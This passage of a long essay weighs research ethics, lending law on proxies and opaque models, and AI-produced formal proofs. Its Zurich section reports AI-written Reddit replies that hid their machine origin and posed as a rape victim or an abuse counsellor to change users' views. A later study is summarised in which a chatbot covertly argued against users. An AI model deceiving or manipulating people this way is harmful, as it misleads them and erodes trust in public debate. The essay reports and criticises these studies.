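First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011) rejected this kind of calculation in reply to Whitney and Schneider. It argued that protecting subjects has always come before speed since the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors. This is a strong reason not to enrol people without their knowledge, even if thousands of future patients would benefit, but it doesn't justify leaving an application in a queue, because the wait protects nobody.

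### Harms prevented and studies never proposed

A full comparison would weigh the lives lost to delay against the harm that boards prevent. An Astral Codex Ten review of Whitney's later book estimates that the stricter system in place since the 1990s causes tens of thousands of deaths per decade and prevents fewer than ten, though both numbers can only be guesses.

When a board refuses a dangerous study, the injuries it prevents leave no record. The police searches that the exclusionary rule prevents are hard to count for the same reason. Hunter says the best available evidence is indirect and comes from the letters in which committees tell researchers what to change. Most of the harms identified in these letters are minor. But a board that reads thousands of harmless protocols might still be worthwhile if it stops one study like Tuskegee, and researchers who know a board will read their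 plans may never propose such a study.

Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what to count as a benefit. Hunter describes an international study whose researchers complained that an overzealous New Zealand committee had hampered their work there. The facts fit equally well with another explanation, that only the New Zealand committee noticed a real risk.

The knowledge lost because of review boards is just as hard to see. Katz points out that researchers who expect trouble drop their plans for original fieldwork and analyse data that a board has already approved. They never submit the original idea, so it doesn't appear in any list of refusals. Students then have fewer examples of such work to learn from, and fewer of them think of doing it. Refusing opaque models would cause a similar hidden loss, because companies would stop building them and nobody would find out what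 they could have predicted.

### Using results from unethical research

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki says that journals should not accept reports of research that violated its principles. This works much like the exclusionary rule. The Common Rule does not tell doctors or journals what to do with the results of a study that should never have taken place.

The main argument for using such results is that the harm is already done, so ignoring the data doesn't help the victims, while using it may save other people. Opponents answer that using it rewards the researchers, encourages others to do the same, makes the user complicit, and exploits the victims a second time.

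In 1942 and 1943 doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put about 300 prisoners into tanks of ice water to learn how German airmen might survive in cold seas. Between 80 and 90 prisoners died. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia at the University of Minnesota, wanted to use the records. Ethical experiments can cool volunteers only slightly, so they can't show how best to rewarm someone close to death. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said he would not publish the Dachau data.

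Deterrence is a weak argument here, because no journal's policy in the 1980s could have influenced doctors in 1942. That leaves complicity and respect for the dead to weigh against the sailors the data might help save, though the data may not be able to save anyone. The surgeon Robert Berger examined the surviving report in 1990 and found no orderly plan, many inconsistencies and evidence that the head of the project had falsified results. If Berger was right, doctors have reason to ignore the data because it is unreliable, and they lose nothing by doing so. We then can't use this case to decide whether they should also ignore such data when it is true.

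For many years China took most of its transplant organs from executed prisoners, who couldn't freely consent. In 2019 the Australian ethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues reviewed 445 papers covering 85,477 transplants in China. They found that 92.5% of the papers didn't state whether the organs came from executed prisoners, though 73% reported approval from an ethics committee. Nineteen papers said no organs came from prisoners but included transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

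Rogers and colleagues called for retractions, and by August 2019 *PLOS ONE* and *Transplantation* had retracted 15 papers. The authors' failure to establish where the organs came from was sufficient grounds. Nobody had to show that the survival rates were wrong, or even that a particular organ came from a prisoner. A defendant has to show much more to get evidence excluded from an American trial.

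The retractions probably did little to prevent executions, because hospitals would have wanted the organs for patients even without any papers. Excluding evidence similarly does little to deter police who search only to seize drugs and don't care about a conviction. The surgeons who wrote the papers did care about publishing, so retraction may encourage them to check and report where organs come from. A retracted paper also normally stays online with a notice attached, so its findings aren't lost.

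### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its members. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, reports that they used AI language models to write replies between November 2024 and March 2025. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models saw only the post. In the personalised group, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from the person's posting history. In the third group, a model trained on earlier successful replies imitated the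 forum's style. A researcher checked each reply, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| **Personalised** | 18% |
| **Generic** | 17% |
| **Forum style** | 9% |
| **Human users** | 3% |

The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped those that were later deleted. This could have inflated the results if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts. If none of the replies on deleted posts would have earned a delta, and deletions affected all three groups equally, the rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%, still above the human figure. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, raises broader doubts, including that the study didn't control for other bots and trolls on the forum.

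The people on the forum didn't know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in a study. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a model to profile users, and their instructions to it, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

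An ethics committee that reviewed the project beforehand called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules, which banned AI comments. This advice wasn't binding, whereas a US board could have required these changes. To waive consent, a US board would also have had to find that the study carried only minimal risk. The university later described the risks as minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

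Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum as a whole, because people may stop arguing there in good faith if they suspect they are talking to bots. This social harm would be just as great if the bots had persuaded nobody, because it comes from running the experiment rather than from its findings.

The moderators asked the university to stop publication. The Decoder reported that they feared it would encourage more such experiments. The researchers answered that people need such findings to defend themselves against manipulation. The university said that it had no power to block publication and that doing so would be out of proportion to the importance of the results. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

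Deterrence is more plausible here than in the Dachau or transplant cases, because academic researchers do experiments largely to publish them. Their reward can also be withheld without hiding the findings. A court has to keep a gun out of the trial because it would help produce the conviction police want, but a journal can deny researchers credit for an article while everyone else still learns what they found. That is roughly what happened in this case. The researchers lost their publication, but Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online, which gave the work more publicity than the moderators would have wanted.

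Other researchers have since studied AI persuasion without planting fake people in a public forum. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. The systems also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

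Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. Users of r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments, so their case is closer to the open conversation, even though the bots hid what they were. The Zurich figures therefore give little reason to think that chatbots could change as many minds among people who haven't asked for an argument.

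## Accurate predictions that lenders may not use

Although a review board may not refuse a study because of how people might apply its findings, American lending law does restrict how lenders apply findings, even correct ones. In 2017, Weinberger gave the example of a model showing that Baptists are generally good credit risks and Episcopalians are not. Even if this were true, lenders couldn't act on it, because the law forbids them to discriminate by religion.

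Weinberger had talked to Andrew Jennings, then a senior vice president at FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores. Jennings told him that anyone who builds a score has to balance what predicts repayment against what the law permits. Weinberger added that FICO couldn't get around the ban on using religion by using a substitute, such as a subscription to *Baptist Week*. Lenders also had to tell applicants why they had turned them down, so FICO tried to supply reasons they could act on, such as eight late credit card payments in the past year.

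The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which sets out the details, impose both the ban and the duty to give reasons. The ban applies to every model, however simple, but the duty to give reasons is harder to meet with an opaque one.

### The barred traits

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. Lenders also may not discriminate against applicants for receiving public assistance or exercising their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), quotes the Act as covering "any aspect of a credit transaction", so a lender can't use a protected trait to set an interest rate.

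A 1976 Senate report objected to refusing people credit because of "characteristics that have nothing to do with his or her creditworthiness". The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, quotes the passage in its suit against the bureau, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The senators' objection was about reliability, so it wouldn't apply to a trait that did predict repayment. But the Act has no exception for accurate predictions based on religion. Only a social reason can justify a ban that broad, such as the unfairness to an Episcopalian who has always paid her bills but is refused a loan because other Episcopalians haven't paid theirs.

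The law makes an exception for age. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as the system doesn't count being 62 or older against an applicant. Lawmakers can thus allow a prediction except when it hurts the people they want to protect.

### Reasons for a refusal

Applicants are entitled to reasons if a lender refuses a loan, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the main reasons and make them specific. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

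A lender has to name the factors it actually scored, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. The official commentary accepts "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with her credit. A lender could therefore use a model that nobody fully understands, as long as the lender could work out which factors lowered each person's score.

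Finding the reason for a refusal can be hard. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has recently changed jobs or moved house. One applicant has done both, and the lender looks for the reason by changing one fact at a time. She would still be refused with her old job, because of the move, and with her old address, because of the new job, so the lender finds neither reason. The lender could try changing two facts at once, but a network with 500 factors has about 125,000 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three.

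The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. Not understanding the algorithm was no defence. Some lenders use a second program to approximate how the algorithm reached its answer. The circular warned that they must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible when the algorithm is hard to interpret. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explains that under a second circular, issued in 2023, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped couldn't just write "purchasing history". It had to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

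The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The law firm Krieg DeVault lists the 2022 circular among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The bureau said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Lenders no longer have the bureau's account of how the duty applies to opaque models, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn reasoning in court, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025).

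This rule is the closest to refusing machine results of all those Weinberger compared with it. It can make a lender give up an accurate prediction because nobody can explain it, even if the lender obtained the data lawfully and used no protected trait. The 2022 circular quotes several grounds for the duty from court rulings and the 1976 Senate report. Only one concerns reliability, which is that a lender that relied on wrong information can correct the mistake. The others are that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and that applicants learn how to improve their credit.

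In 2017 lenders seemed to lose very little knowledge by meeting the duty. Jennings said that FICO had recently compared its manually built scores with machine learning prototypes that used the same variables, and had found an insignificant difference. This was one company's account of its own prototypes, and it is now almost ten years old. The comparison also didn't test machine learning on data that FICO's manual model didn't use, such as thousands of individual bank transactions.

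### How a postcode brings the group back

Removing a protected trait from a model doesn't always remove the information about it, because permitted data may carry that information too. Such data is called a proxy. The magazine subscription is a proxy for religion, but the most familiar proxy is an address.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 borrowers. 5% of group A default, and 10% of group B. The law forbids the lender from using group membership, so the lender uses postcode, which matches group 90% of the time. Within each group, people default at the same rate wherever they live.

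| | Group A | Group B | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **North** | 900 people, 45 defaults | 100 people, 10 defaults | 5.5% |
| **South** | 100 people, 5 defaults | 900 people, 90 defaults | 9.5% |

The model predicts a 5.5% chance of default for everyone in the north and 9.5% for everyone in the south. For group A the average prediction is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 5.9%. For group B it is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 9.1%. The groups' actual default rates differ by 5 points, and their average predictions still differ by 3.2 points even though the model was never given anyone's group.

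The model also makes new mistakes. A member of group A who lives in the south has a 5% chance of defaulting, but the lender treats her as a 9.5% risk because of her neighbours.

If postcode matches group at a rate m, the share of the difference between groups that remains in predictions based on postcode is (2m − 1)². This is 64% when m is 90%, and 16%, or 0.8 points of a 5-point difference, when m is 70%. But a model can combine weak clues, and if the model is opaque, nobody may notice. If three unrelated facts each match group 70% of the time, the majority of the three matches it about 78% of the time.

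Real proxies usually predict something in their own right. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission studied car insurers' use of credit histories to predict claims. Adding this information raised the average predicted risk of African American drivers by 10%, but only about a tenth of the increase arose because credit history was standing in for race. The rest remained after the researchers took race into account. In a 2022 study of millions of US mortgages, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning predicted default better than older methods, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit. Most of this difference came from the model finding complicated patterns in the permitted data, and little from its reconstructing race. Removing every proxy would therefore leave much of the gap.

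### Responses to proxies

The simplest response is to bar the proxy as well. Without group or postcode, the lender in the example can only predict a 7.5% chance of default for everybody. Suppose it refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 8%.

| The model uses | Group A approved | Group B approved | Defaults per 1,000 loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Group** | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| **Postcode** | 90% | 10% | 55 |
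| **Neither** | 100% | 100% | 75 |

Barring the proxy gets every member of group B a loan, and the lender's defaults rise from 55 to 75 per thousand loans. But if the lender's default limit is 7%, a model without group or postcode approves nobody. Whether the ban expands or restricts credit therefore depends on how much risk lenders can bear.

Barring proxies also has no natural stopping point. Income, savings and length of employment all differ between racial groups, so a lender who dropped every variable correlated with race would have little left to predict with.

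A regulator can instead test the outcome. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group. Under the effects test, which Regulation B recognised until 2026, such a practice could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint, it was unlawful if it had no legitimate justification or if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

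The postcode model approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, so the lender would have had to justify it. The lender could point out that southerners default more often. A challenger might then show that payment records predict default just as well and differ less between the two groups, and the lender would have to switch. This gives up almost no accuracy, but it helps only if a good alternative exists. The Federal Trade Commission tried but failed to build a credit-based insurance score that predicted claims well and narrowed the gaps between racial groups.

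A lender can also include the protected trait when training a model and then ignore it when scoring people, as the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011. In the example, a model trained on both postcode and group would give postcode no weight, because it makes no difference once group is taken into account. The lender would then score everyone as if they had the average mix of groups, which gives 7.5% for all. If northerners in both groups had defaulted less often, perhaps because jobs in the north were steadier, the model would have kept that difference, whereas dropping postcode altogether would have lost it.

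To do this, though, the lender needs to know which group each person belongs to, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages. Lenders can estimate race from names and addresses, with some errors. They could also be accused of breaking the ban on using protected traits, even if they use one only in training.

A more direct adjustment is to set a higher risk limit for group B. Two southerners with the same predicted risk of 9.5% would then get different answers because one is in group A and the other in group B. More of group B would get loans, but the lender would be violating the Act. A milder version of this objection applies to the effects test. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports lenders' argument that such a rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices. A lender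 that reviews its results by race and then picks the model with the smaller gap has taken race into account, but it can still apply that model in the same way to every applicant.

### Who pays when a predictor is barred

Economists object that barring an accurate predictor moves the cost of defaults onto people who are less likely to default. Suppose the lender charges an upfront fee that just covers its expected losses on a $1,000 loan, and that borrowers who default repay nothing. If the model uses group, members of A pay $50 and members of B pay $100. If it uses neither group nor postcode, everyone pays $75, so each member of A pays $25 towards B's losses.

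Some members of A may decide that the loan isn't worth the $75 fee. If half of A leaves, the expected loss on the remaining 1,500 loans averages about $83. The lender then raises the fee, and more members of A leave.

A ban that binds every lender limits this, since no competitor can offer group A a $50 fee. Borrowers can still choose not to borrow, and people buying insurance may act on facts that their insurer doesn't use. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that Americans who carry the gene for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance.

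But the spiral of rising prices doesn't always happen. In 1993 New York made health insurers charge individuals and small firms the same price regardless of age, sex or health. Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared New York with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no sign that the rule had reduced the share of people with insurance, although many moved to cheaper plans that restricted their choice of doctor.

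A 2004 European Union directive banned insurers from setting prices by sex, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception because it had no time limit and so worked against equal treatment. The ruling did not depend on the statistics being wrong. From 21 December 2012, insurers could no longer charge young women less than young men for new car policies on the basis of sex, even though young women had fewer serious accidents.

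In Britain, occupation supplied some of the information that insurers lost when they could no longer use a driver's sex, much as postcode did in the example. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared car insurance quotes from before and after the change. Among young drivers, those in mostly male occupations came to pay more relative to those in mostly female ones.

Customers' choices can also reveal information. In 2009, before the EU court's decision, Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild modelled a similar ban in the British market for annuities, which turn savings into an income for life. Women live longer, so a common price transfers money to them from men. But insurers can offer contracts that pay more in the early years, which appeal to people who expect to die sooner. The economists estimated that such contracts could undo up to half of the transfer,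 leaving at least half in place.

A ban can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In a study published in 2022, Stephanie Kelley and colleagues used data from an international online lender to simulate different countries' rules. Barring the use of gender, as American law does, substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits. Women repaid more reliably than would be expected from the other information about them, and a model without data on gender couldn't account for this.

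Supporters of the bans answer the economic objection by arguing that the difference in default rates may partly result from earlier lending. This argument doesn't depend on how many customers leave. Someone who has to pay $100 for a loan has less left to repay it with than someone who pays $50. If lenders charge members of group B more because of the group's default record, they help produce the next year's record. The prediction can be accurate every year while the higher charges based on it keep the group's default rate high.

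### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, and adopted it as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

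Lenders still may not use protected traits, and they must still give reasons. But they may now use a neutral criterion that works as a proxy unless someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. A lender who uses postcode because it predicts default therefore faces much less legal risk under Regulation B than one who uses it to keep out group B, even though both approve the same people.

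An opaque model might infer applicants' religion from hundreds of purchases without anyone having planned it, and the rule wouldn't cover that. Opacity would also make it easier for a lender to hide intentional discrimination.

The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer loans to groups that had trouble getting them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. This ends one of the few lawful ways they had to consider these traits openly.

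The bureau argues that the Act doesn't mention effects, and that earlier regulators had relied only on congressional committee reports. The National Fair Housing Alliance answers that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, words the Supreme Court had used when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but in 2015 it allowed them under the Fair Housing Act. That law also covers mortgages, so the bureau's change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

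Federal agencies are enforcing disparate impact rules less. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing them in August. States can keep their own rules, but the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging New Jersey's new one in federal court.

The alliance sued the bureau in May, together with another non-profit group and two companies that check lenders' models for discrimination. The companies have a commercial stake, since they say the rule has led lenders to cut back on their services. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second case on 29 October (Rouzer,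 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in the first case to appeal and thinks the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court.

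## Whether a result nobody can explain counts as knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether a lender gives up knowledge when it drops an accurate model because it can't explain the model's answers. The lender does give up knowledge if a reliable method is enough for knowing which applicants will default. But if knowing requires reasons that a person can grasp, the lender never had that knowledge and has lost only some good guesses.

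Whether an unexplained result is called knowledge matters less than the dispute over definitions suggests. Checking the barometer helped the hiker whether or not she understood air pressure, and a correct warning of schizophrenia helps a patient equally under either definition. Refusing to use such a result loses the same benefit even if knowledge is defined strictly enough to exclude it. Theories of knowledge are more useful for working out when a person is entitled to rely on a result.

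### Reasons, reliability and shared knowledge

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour defended the demand for reasons with a story about a clairvoyant named Norman. Norman's power is reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought Norman was not justified in believing this, because as far as Norman could tell it was only a hunch.

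According to the rival theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set it out in 1979. It explains how a small child can know there is a dog in the garden without knowing anything about how eyes work. On the simplest version of the theory, Norman knows where the President is.

A hospital with a well-tested network is better placed than Norman. Suppose its staff have checked the network's predictions for 10,000 patients against what happened, and 9,500 of the predictions were right. The doctors can't say why a particular patient is likely to fall ill, but they have a good reason to believe the network, and anyone can examine that reason. They fail only a stricter test, which requires understanding why the prediction is true.

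This problem is usually called epistemic opacity, a term the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced when writing about computer simulations with more steps than anyone could follow. By his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human beings could never know all those parts. The invented fever network is opaque to a doctor only until she sees its weights, but Deep Patient may be essentially opaque.

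In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, the grounds for trust are how people have tested the program, whether its results stay stable when the assumptions change, how well similar programs have done, and what experts contributed to building it. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in 2021. They added that trusting a result doesn't by itself justify a doctor in acting on it, so objections to using a result can remain even when there is good evidence that it is right.

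Opacity worsens a weakness in reliabilism. Suppose the hospital's test included 200 patients with kidney disease, and the network was right about only 120 of them. The prediction for the next such patient comes from a process that is right 95% of the time across all patients, but 60% of the time for those with kidney disease. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which rate applies the generality problem. If doctors could follow the model's reasoning, they might notice that it mishandles kidney disease before it harmed anyone. With an opaque model, somebody has to think of the group and test it separately.

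Another theory is that knowledge can be spread across many people. In 1985 John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the whole result alone. He concluded that either people can know things on evidence that only others have, or a group can know what no member knows. In 2017 Weinberger extended this to tools, drawing on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that people do some of their thinking with objects outside their heads.

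Hardwig's example of the physicists doesn't settle the case of neural networks, because each part of the experiment had someone on the team who understood it. Nobody at the hospital understands how the network gets from a patient's records to a prediction. Counting the network as part of the group only helps if a reliable part is enough for knowledge even when nobody understands it, which is what reliabilists and their critics disagree about.

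### Questioning the experts

Weinberger accepted that no one person could confirm that the Higgs boson exists, since the discovery took a huge network of machines, engineers and physicists. But he thought you could in theory interview each person involved and decide whether they deserved your trust, which you can't do with a neural network.

The interviews would do most people little good. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that a specialist's reasoning is already a black box to a layperson, and that a patient would need similar training to follow all of a doctor's reasoning. People still rightly leave their homes when forecasters warn of a hurricane. Ross argues that people want transparency in AI mainly as a sign that it is trustworthy, and that they might be able to establish its trustworthiness in other ways.

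This answers Weinberger only in part. A patient who can't follow one cardiologist's reasoning can go to another, who can follow it and object to it. If nobody can follow a network's reasoning, no specialist can do this for the patient. Weinberger's contrast therefore holds for what a whole community can check, but not for what most individuals can check.

Experts' explanations are also less informative than they seem. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it. A radiologist's account of a snap judgment may be no more accurate, and you may learn more from her record of past diagnoses than from interviewing her.

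Defenders of the contrast can reply that experts share standards of conduct and can be punished for breaking them. A doctor is supposed to admit when she is unsure, and she can lose her licence. A model can't be punished, but the law can penalise people instead, as it does when it holds a bank responsible for its model's decisions, even if they don't understand the model's mistakes. Shared standards are harder to replace. A hospital doesn't need to run an experiment to find out that any competent doctor would stop if she noticed that a file belonged to the wrong patient, but it does need one to find out whether a network would.

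How much these differences matter depends on whether people ever learn the right answer. In a validation study, researchers measure how often a model is right on cases whose answers are known, and a hospital can learn more from this than from interviewing an expert. Employers can't run the same test on applicants they reject, because they never see how those applicants would have done the job.

### The four-colour theorem

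Mathematics is a cleaner test, because people can be surer of a proof than of any medical prediction and still not understand it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

To prove that four colours are enough for any map, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five and considered the smallest one. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it and needing five colours would lead to a smaller map that also needed five. This contradicts the assumption that they had started with the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The calculation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

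The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-color theorem wasn't a proof in the traditional sense, because no person could survey it, meaning go through all of it and see that it worked. Readers had to accept a machine's report, which he thought made the theorem partly a matter of experiment. He imagined a genius among Martian mathematicians, called Simon, whose proofs are so good that his colleagues start to accept results merely because he says he has checked them.

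Tymoczko didn't doubt the four-color theorem, and he thought people had better grounds for trusting computers than his imagined Martians had for trusting the mathematician Simon. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way of checking it, so Appel and Haken had changed how proofs are checked, not what a proof is. On both views, confidence in the theorem depends on how good the check was.

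People can miss mistakes even when they check a proof themselves. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that was short enough for anyone in the field to read. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

In a machine-checked proof, unlike Appel and Haken's, a computer program verifies every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how writing such proofs has become faster. People needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how tightly spheres can be packed. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

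On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years.

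Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to assess such code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof passed all four of his tests within about a day.

| Question | What could go wrong | What the checkers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
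| **Does the formal statement mean what people think?** | A small slip changes the theorem | Used a statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| **Does the code compile?** | Part of it is missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it |
| **Does it prove that statement?** | The code proves something else under the same name | Compared the two statements with two separate tools |
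| **Is the proof valid?** | It exploits a bug in Lean | Ran several independent checkers, two of which have their own proofs of soundness |

Buzzard illustrated the first problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way of writing this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the formal statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

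The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. At the time, the Lean and Mathlib communities had not yet posted their results. They have since vouched for the proof's correctness, which is a form of responsibility, and they have better grounds for doing so than the readers of most long proofs.

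Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the same day Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another attempted proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, but readers with AI models reported problems within about eight hours. People could read the draft, as they could Kempe's proof, but that didn't make it correct.

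A formal proof and a neural network both consist of an enormous number of simple steps that nobody can take in as a whole. Each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, so if every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. But a network can add and multiply correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, so checking its arithmetic doesn't help a doctor determine whether the patient is ill.

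### What people added to the Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it made mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI's AI produced a proof in autumn 2026, and the company gave it to a committee of five experts to examine before release. The committee's fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

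The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The Lean checks couldn't have caught this weakness, because the theorem was true and the proof was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

Other projects have had similar gaps. In October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and Buzzard reported on Xena that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proved only a corollary. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. They found that the formal proof didn't correspond to the written one, so checking the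 formal proof didn't verify the written argument.

These reasons for caution concern reliability, and they require people to understand what a theorem claims, which is much easier than understanding why it is true. Hospital staff likewise need to understand what a medical model predicts. A network trained on old records may predict who will receive a diagnosis, which isn't always the same as who will be ill, and the staff can find this out without following its calculations.

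The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which is something no proof checker assesses. Credit had already caused trouble in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Two human researchers had been working on the problem at the same time, according to Smithsonian magazine. Failure to credit people is a social reason for objecting to a paper, and the objection would be just as strong if everyone understood the proof.

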